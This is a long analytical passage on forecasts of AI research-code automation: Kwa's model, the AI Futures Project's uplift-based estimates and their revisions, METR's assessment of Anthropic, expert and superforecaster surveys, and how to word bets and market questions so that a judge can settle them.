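The AI Futures Model kept the assumption about whether doublings get easier. Thomas Kwa criticises this assumption in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* because it can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. One user who made every doubling equally hard got 2042. The late dates are probably due to the model's assumption that growth in computing power slows after about 2030, which slows progress towards the milestone if AI hasn't reached it by then.

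In February 2026 Kwa built an alternative in about 15 hours, with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no time horizon. It follows f, the fraction of AI research that AI has automated. He assumes that automated work takes almost no time and can't make up for the work that people still do, so

uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

Kwa put f, the automated share of the work, between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2 times. In the model, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the ratio of automated to remaining work by the same factor.

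The midpoints of Kwa's ranges give a rough estimate. The ratio of automated to unautomated work starts at 0.6 (37.5% to 62.5%) and rises 2.7-fold for every 17-fold increase in effective compute, which was growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. At that constant growth rate, the ratio would reach 99, or 99% automation, in late 2031. In Kwa's simulations, the growth rate changes over time. Automation speeds up software progress, but further improvements get harder to find, and growth in computing power slows around the end of the decade. The median date in the simulations is 2032.

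Kwa made several assumptions that push the date later. For example, AI never automates quite all of the work in his model, whereas in the AI Futures Model it eventually does. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate the next part of the work. Both parameters would have to be near the slow end of their ranges to push the date past 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

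He puts little weight on the exact year. He would like to test the model on earlier data, as titotal wanted the AI Futures Project to do, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is hardly any data to test it on.

### Extrapolating uplift minus one

The AI Futures Project made similar criticisms of its own method in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and that people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. They added two other ways to set the threshold for an Automated Coder and give the most weight to the one based on coding uplift.

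An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one is the part that AI adds. The simple version of the method assumes this part doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made coding at leading companies twice as fast, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that uplift would be about 20 when an Automated Coder arrived.

The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Calculating the growth from 2 to 20 without first subtracting one would give 3.3 doublings, which is too few.

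An uplift of 20 is roughly what one would expect when very little coding still needs a person, though it sounds like far more than a company would need before it preferred its AI to its engineers. If engineers still had to do a twentieth of the coding at their old speed, they could be at most 20 times as fast overall, however quickly AI did the rest. The full AI Futures Model puts the uplift at 32 in its median case.

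The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's values at a time.

| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04, about the lowest he considers possible | April 2030 |
| Uplift is now 4, as in Anthropic's spring poll | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 8 months | June 2029 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

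These dates span less than three years, while Kwa found a span of 21 years for a single parameter of the horizon method. This comparison makes the uplift method look somewhat better than it is, because the simple version leaves out any slowdown in the growth of computing power.

Kwa's 2032 is also closer to Kokotajlo's dates than it looks. In Kwa's model, 99% automation means an uplift of 100, but an uplift of 20 needs only 95% automation, which the rough calculation above would put in late 2029. His model also covers all of AI research, including the choice of experiments, so its dates should be later than a date for coding alone.

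The uplift method's weakness is its data. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Mythos Preview. The forecasters count seven months between the two reports, though Anthropic began using Mythos internally about five months after Sonnet's release. The uplift above 1 rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

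They argue that exaggeration by staff doesn't matter much if it stays constant. That holds if people always overstate the added part of the uplift (the uplift minus one) by the same factor. But a small error in the early figure greatly changes the estimated growth, because the added part was small then. If the true uplift with Sonnet 4.5 was 1.5, the added part grew only sixfold. The two polls also differ in design. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean.

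The third method uses a leading AI company's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue times 12), which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters guess what that revenue would be when such a company first has an Automated Coder, then calculate when it would reach that level. They expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. If the required revenue were ten times today's, sixfold annual growth would reach it in about 15 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

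All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's estimates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three methods use the same model, with the same assumptions about computing power and feedback. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

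### How the forecasts have changed

The table gives each forecaster's overall median, including adjustments for anything the models leave out. Dates for different milestones aren't comparable.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Forecaster | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | April 2025 | Jurkovic | 2028 | Both models gave 2027; he allowed for outside factors |
| Superhuman Coder | April 2025 | Lifland | 2030 | Models gave 2027 and 2028; he allowed for undiscovered mistakes |
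| Superhuman Coder | April 2025 | FutureSearch | 2033 | Model gave 2032; they allowed for outside factors |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | New model, with less help from AI before full automation |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Lifland | Early 2032 | The same new model |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | METR's new tasks and results; doubling time cut from 5.5 to 4 months; required horizon cut from three years to one |
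| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2030 | METR's new tasks and results; doubling time cut from 5.5 to 4.5 months |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | Three methods agreed; one month earlier to reflect the pace of events against AI 2027 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | Lifland | January 2030 | New methods, with extra time for model errors and shortages of training data |
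| Automated Coder | August 2026 | Halstead | January 2029 | His first forecast, with extra time for unknown difficulties |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | Model forecast |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Before November 2026 | Lifland | About 2030 | Earlier forecast, given for comparison |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | All the update's authors | 2027 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

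In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the scenario as a forecast that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2030 because much of the probability lies in later years.

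In April 2025, Lifland forecast that the Superhuman Coder would arrive in 2030. In January 2026, he forecast early 2032 for the Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone, so his timeline moved later by more than the difference between the two dates.

Most of the shift back to an earlier date in April 2026 came from the shorter doubling time. Going from Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon to three years of work takes about 10.5 doublings, which would take 58 months at 5.5 months each or 42 at four months each. Cutting the requirement to one year of work removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The full model moved Kokotajlo's median by only about a year and a half, since it doesn't assume that every doubling takes equally long.

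Kokotajlo and colleagues say that Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The same model had already moved his forecast through its effect on METR's trend, so he may have counted it twice. But the change is defensible, because what an AI with a 12-hour horizon could do in practice was new evidence about how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. He and his colleagues also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who still expected automated research even sooner.

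The August medians leave out how much the forecasters differ about the later years.

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three thought the milestone could arrive within a year. Kokotajlo thought it very unlikely to arrive after 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 44 years. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He worried, among other things, that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the growth in uplift.

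In August the forecasters also began basing all their dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some had ignored any slowdown caused by governments or companies, although the project's documents implied that they had allowed for it.

### The November forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher

METR's assessment of Anthropic led to the largest change. METR put the acceleration at 1.9-fold and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). On 10 November they all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development.

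This milestone is an Automated Coder that also chooses the experiments, so anyone who expects it in 2027 must think an Automated Coder is at least as likely to arrive by the end of that year. Lifland's forecast therefore implies an Automated Coder at least two years earlier than he had predicted in August. Kokotajlo's implies a much smaller change, because he had already expected one in November 2027.

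Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
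| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods start from METR's assessment or Anthropic's own data. If those sources overstate progress, nearly all the dates are too early. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision, so extrapolating its automation levels to a date when nearly all of them do is particularly uncertain.

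The February date comes from the least tested part of the AI Futures Model. In August, fewer than 4% of the 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings had a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026, so the forecasters would be relying on fewer than 400 unusual runs. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later. They said the method was still useful for estimating how further automation would change the pace.

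Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog TheZvi, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described how fast they were moving.

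In practice, his forecast is close to the project's. Two people who put the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 at 45% and 55% would make nearly the same plans, although the first would report a median of 2028 and the second 2027. Neither would expect to gain much from an even-odds bet with the other.

### How well the models have done

None of the project's median dates has passed yet, so its record consists mainly of its intermediate predictions. In August the forecasters judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, depending on which measures they counted. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

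Uplift, the measure closest to an engineer's job, was the furthest behind. An earlier grading put it at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The overall pace was higher, at 65%, because it also counted things like benchmark scores and data centres. The shortfall in uplift was partly due to the forecasters having since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point.

Three months later they calculated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress may have sped up in the autumn, but the August estimate of uplift may also have been too low, or METR's November estimate too high.

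If METR is right, the August model badly underestimated the speed-up from AI, the quantity that matters most to its forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave the speed-up METR reported less than a 4% chance. In December 2025 the project had also moved its dates later because it expected less help from AI before full automation, which now looks like a mistake. Other forecasters did no better. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By late September, before METR published, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

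But METR might be wrong. It would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, AI's contribution would be 1.24. If the overall speed-up is 1.9 but AI caused only half of the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.45. The August model presumably assigned a much higher probability to both 1.24 and 1.45 than to 1.7.

How much a bettor should shift away from the slower August model depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. Suppose a bettor starts by giving equal probability to the August model, which gave a speed-up of 1.7 a 4% chance, and a faster model, which gave it a 50% chance. If METR's estimate were certainly correct, the August model's probability would fall to 4/54, or about 7%. If METR could easily have reached the same estimate by mistake, so that there was a 20% chance of seeing it even if the August model was right, that probability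 would fall only to 20/70, or about 29%.

The forecasters' agreement adds little independent evidence for METR's estimate, because several of them changed their minds in response to the same partly redacted report. The AI Futures Project names METR's assessment as the largest single influence on its new dates, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who make these forecasts as a small world.

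The size of the changes is a better guide to how uncertain the date is. Between January and November 2026, Lifland's stated or implied forecast for an Automated Coder moved more than four years earlier, from early 2032 to no later than the end of 2027. The models' intervals included both dates, but their medians shifted too much for a one-year difference between two forecasters to be meaningful.

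## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Larger and more varied groups expect advanced AI later than the AI Futures Project does, sometimes by decades. But the surveys below covered test scores, the pace of AI progress, or machines that can do every job. None covered when a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so a bettor has to work out how each question relates to research code.

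### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who ranked near the top of a large forecasting tournament or did very well on the forecasting website Good Judgment Open.

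*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The Forecasting Research Institute puts that model's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, while Naam puts it at four hours. By either figure, AI had made most or all of the year's expected progress by early May.

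The panel also forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile because they imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours by the end of 2030 means doubling every 39 months. The superforecasters' answers imply doubling every 20 months over that second period. Some panellists may have expected METR to run out of tasks hard enough to measure such a horizon, which was a real problem at the time. It seems more likely that most of them answered the two questions separately, without calculating what one implied for the other.

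GPT-6 Astra may already have reached the eight-hour milestone. If its 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is a quarter or a fifth of that, as with Mythos, then its 80% horizon is roughly 8 to 10 hours. A strict judge might reject the 40-hour figure because it is second-hand, but the median expert's date is now hard to defend.

The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) relates much less closely to an engineer's job. The question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. The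 superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so it implies only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). Experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 on the same condition, or about 20% overall. An AI that replaced every machine-learning engineer but was a mediocre lawyer would not meet the definition. But the definition is looser on cost than an employer's would be, since a company saves nothing by replacing an engineer with a system that costs five times as much.

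In an earlier round, from November and December 2025, the panel forecast entry-level hiring at the top 15 technology companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* puts the share of new hires with no more than a year of experience at 7%, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected it to stay close to 7% through 2040. Some panellists blamed AI and others the economy. The share doesn't measure total hiring, so the forecast is compatible with both steady employment and large cuts at every level.

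These medians also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the variation in experts' forecasts came about equally from differences between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed academic AI researchers four times since 2016. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered almost the same questions as in the earlier surveys, so the forecast dates can be compared over time. One question was about a task that machine-learning engineers do, downloading a large language model and fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports at least a 50% chance that AI could do this by itself by 2028. Agents could already do it by 2026,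 when one trained language models as part of a longer study of personality traits for Kirgis and colleagues.

AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 but published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the newest agents first, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues.

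The surveys ask each researcher one of two questions about full automation, chosen at random. The first is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows when researchers put the chance at 50%.

| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
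|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This difference is called a framing effect, because two descriptions of nearly the same event get very different answers. If anything, the order should be reversed, because an occupation can be treated as one long, complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Reluctance to use the machines shouldn't explain the gap, since respondents were told to consider what is feasible, not what society would adopt. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large.

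One plausible explanation is that respondents picture a "task" as something short with a clear result, and an "occupation" as the work of a colleague who deals with whatever comes up. Similarly, a person asked about research code may give a much earlier date for AI being able to write, run and debug an experiment than for AI being able to replace a machine-learning engineer. Neither answer is a plain error, but a bettor shouldn't use a survey answer to one question as an answer to the other.

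Combining answers to both wordings of the 2023 question gives a range too wide to be much help in choosing between 2027 and 2030. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. The result was a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a range of 55 years. The forecast also covers all human work, including physical work.

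### The chance that AI progress triples in speed

The panels and surveys above are mostly about what AI will be able to do. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up sharply. The question was how likely it was that "before 2029, there is a two-year period" in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, if effective compute grew a thousandfold in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold again in two years.

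The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The deadline is stricter than it looks, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning of 2027. Even if progress tripled in speed in late 2027, the answer could still be no.

Participants then re-estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, assuming AI had reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, but the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought the acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

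An expert could expect AI to handle month-long research projects and still put the chance of a threefold acceleration at about one in five. This fits the argument that computing power limits research even when implementation is fast. A low probability of acceleration therefore doesn't imply a low probability that AI will replace engineers.

The study had only eight experts, so one person changing their mind could shift the median noticeably, and METR warns that participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The study came out 15 months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The 1.9-fold speed-up in that assessment isn't directly comparable, because it covers one company and measures the change from a more recent period.

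### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's progress in coding. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It had found the same pattern in a 2025 study of three older benchmarks.

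The LiveCodeBench result is less dramatic in absolute terms because the set had only 15 hard problems. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. Both scores are far above the forecast, and they may differ because the benchmark's problems change over time.

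A group with very different views did better. The survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares some of their forecasts with those of the Institute's experts.

| What they forecast | Who | Median forecast | Result |
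|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Institute's experts | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Institute's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | Newsletter group | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Newsletter group | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Newsletter group | 62% | 82% |
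| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Newsletter group | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion a year |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and the human experts score 1. The newsletter group's forecast was almost exactly right for this test, the closest to an engineer's work, although the result came from a single model on five of the seven tasks. The group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

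One year of accurate forecasts isn't enough to judge whose long-term dates to trust. In the newsletter group, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything only after 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect high benchmark scores and still give a late date because they think the scores show little about real work. Much of the disagreement about replacing engineers is over what benchmark scores show, so another year of good scores won't settle it.

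Todd, who joined the Institute's panel in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He acknowledges that his own prediction of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 was much too low, though it was well above the panel's average.

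The panel has since raised its expectations slightly. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, it rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This is a vague measure of how views on coding have changed. On the more concrete eight-hour question, the superforecasters now give an earlier date than the experts.

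### Why the specialised forecasts are earlier

Much of the difference comes from the scope of the questions. An Automated Coder has to do one kind of work at one company, whereas the AI Impacts questions cover every task or occupation and the Institute's AGI question covers every desk job. Someone could sensibly expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI, as the Institute defines it, in 2045.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 also assumes that nobody substantially slows development, while the panels' forecasts include the chance that somebody does. That chance makes an early date less likely, so a panellist can give a later median than a specialist even if they agree about the technology.

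These reasons don't explain the forecasts on the eight-hour question, which concerns a narrow software milestone. The experts seem to have given too little weight to the recent trend. Todd says many of his early forecasts fell halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, because he didn't know which would last. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though on an exponential trend it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who build models are less likely to make the second mistake, because they have to choose a growth rate and calculate with it. But people who already expect AI to advance quickly may be more inclined to spend months building such models, which would partly explain why they agree.

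The surveys are also older than the evidence that changed the specialists' views. When academics answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, the best model on METR's tasks had a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes. The Institute's panel answered in spring 2026, before OpenAI published its agents' success rates and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses more recent company data to argue that the leading developers are close to handing all execution of their research work to AI. It cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November.

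That argument goes too far, because in October OpenAI's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks. But a panellist who saw both figures today would probably not give 2030 for the eight-hour milestone. The panel's 2030 forecast should therefore carry less weight in a bet on research code than the panel's size and expertise suggest, and the AI Impacts dates should carry very little.

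## Wording a claim that a judge can settle

Two people can agree on everything AI has done and still disagree about who won a bet on it. Prediction-market traders have a slang word for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet because of its exact terms, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Several forecasts, bets and market questions about AI have already had this kind of problem, and their wording helps show how to word a claim about research code.

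### What counts as 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all the code. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure (Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

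Three days later Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced". A photo caption in the same article omitted the "may" from the prediction that AI would write all code within a year. By autumn, whether Amodei had been right depended on which code one counted.

| Code counted | AI's estimated share in autumn 2025 | Had it reached 90%? |
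|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 40%, or 20–25% of code in finished products | No |
| Code merged across Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| Code merged by some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Unclear |

The figures for all code come from The Information, which asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is a poor source, but the true share was very probably far below 90%. The Anthropic estimates come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which relies partly on private conversations with the company's staff. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when pressed.

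The forecast didn't define which code counted, so Redwood Research had to write a rule before it could reach a verdict. The rule included merged code of a kind that employees write or might have written, even if nobody would have bothered to write it by hand. It excluded synthetic data, code that models produce during their own training and, probably, one-off scripts. By this rule, the forecast had failed after seven months. The rule is sensible, but a critic wrote it after the deadline, and Amodei never agreed to it.

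A bet should also name the publication that settles it. In January 2026, Boris Cherny said that AI was writing practically all of Anthropic's code, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). Four months later, and 14 months after the forecast, Anthropic put the official share at more than 80%. Cherny's account implied a share well above 90%, but the official figure was consistent with a share above or below 90%.

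Even a precise version of this claim would reveal little about replacement, because AI also writes code that would not otherwise exist (Daring Fireball, *Claim Chowder*, 2026).

Amodei later called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said people had misread him as predicting that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He then set out a scale: 90% of lines, all lines, 90% of an engineer's complete tasks, all of today's tasks and, last, 90% less demand for engineers. A bet has to specify one point on such a scale.

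### A bet that gives judges broad discretion

In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet, at odds of 10 to 1, on whether AI systems could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus is a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until that autumn. A panel of judges whom both accept will settle the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide.

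The only programming task requires the AI to reliably write "bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert, without just combining existing libraries. The terms don't specify a success rate for "reliably" or a way to verify that so much code has no bugs. Few human engineers could meet the standard if a judge took it literally.

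Three other tasks require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage needs eight tasks to win and only seven others remain, so the bet may depend on how the judges rate a screenplay. He could also win even if AI fails the programming task, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether AI can replace engineers.

The bettors usefully specified that a task need only be feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort, so that Brundage doesn't lose merely because nobody tried it. However, judges may have to guess what an untested system could have done.

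The task of translating proofs into a form that software can check was made easier and clearer after a mathematician raised concerns. The AI now needs to handle only proofs that rest on existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that lead back to them with limited extra reading, but it must succeed on all 20 papers. A system that gets 95% of such papers right would get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and one that gets 99% right would do so 82% of the time. Because no failures are allowed, a small difference in ability or a single grading mistake can change who wins.

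### Rewriting a bet until both sides accept it

*AI Magazine* used to run a column of bets between researchers. In *The AI Bookie*, Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues (2020) describe a negotiation that took about a year and began with the claim that machine learning would rely less on data labelled by people. The bettors then met cases they couldn't classify. A doctor's diagnosis of depression is plainly a human label, but a diagnosis of high blood pressure follows almost automatically from a number that a pharmacy machine can measure.

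The bettors gave up on defining reliance on human-labelled data and agreed to count papers instead. The side that expects a decline wins if a smaller share of papers at three conferences uses such data in 2025 than in 2020. Each year they draw 60 papers at random from each conference. One bettor from each side reads each paper, and the column's editors settle disagreements. Papers without a consensus don't count. The printed bet records that both sides accepted these criteria.

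The fall must also be statistically significant at the 5% level, which favours the sceptics. If 60% of papers used human labels in 2020, the 2025 sample would have to show a drop of about nine points. A real drop of five points would win the bet only about one time in four. The test is a legitimate choice, since some rule must decide unclear cases, but both sides should work out such numbers before they agree on the odds.

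A count of papers that use human labels is only an indirect measure of reliance on them, because researchers could use labels in as many papers as before while needing far fewer in each. A bet on an Automated Coder has the same problem. No judge can watch a company choose between its engineers and its AI, so the bettors need to agree on a substitute measure that is close enough.

### Market questions about machine-learning engineers

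Manifold is a website where people trade play money on questions that any user can write. The user who writes a question usually also decides the answer. The Manifold question *AI for AI 1* is about when AI will do "intern-level" machine-learning engineering, and *AI for AI 2* is about when it will do "senior-level" work.

| | Intern level | Senior level |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Turns one into a rough draft that runs, bugs allowed | Implements, tests and benchmarks one from the paper alone |
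| Training across many processors | Only if it takes a single setting | Writes, tests and debugs the code |
| Speeding up code | Not required | Required |
| New methods | Not required | Suggests and implements small changes |
| Overall standard | The creator could use it instead of hiring an intern | Better than engineers at an ordinary start-up, worse than those at leading AI companies |

The senior-level question has two clauses worth copying. One defines the job as it was in 2024, so the answer doesn't change if engineers stay employed doing different work. The other requires a deployed system that does the job itself, which rules out a chatbot that could only talk a person through it.

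According to their own text, both questions will be resolved somewhat subjectively, and this probably affected the prices. Traders gave intern-level engineering a 75% chance by the start of 2026 and 78% by the start of 2027. Most of their doubt was probably about how the creator would judge systems that already existed, because if it had been about the technology, another year of rapid progress should have added more than three points. Only four traders had bet on the senior-level question, so its 50% for the start of 2027 carries almost no information.

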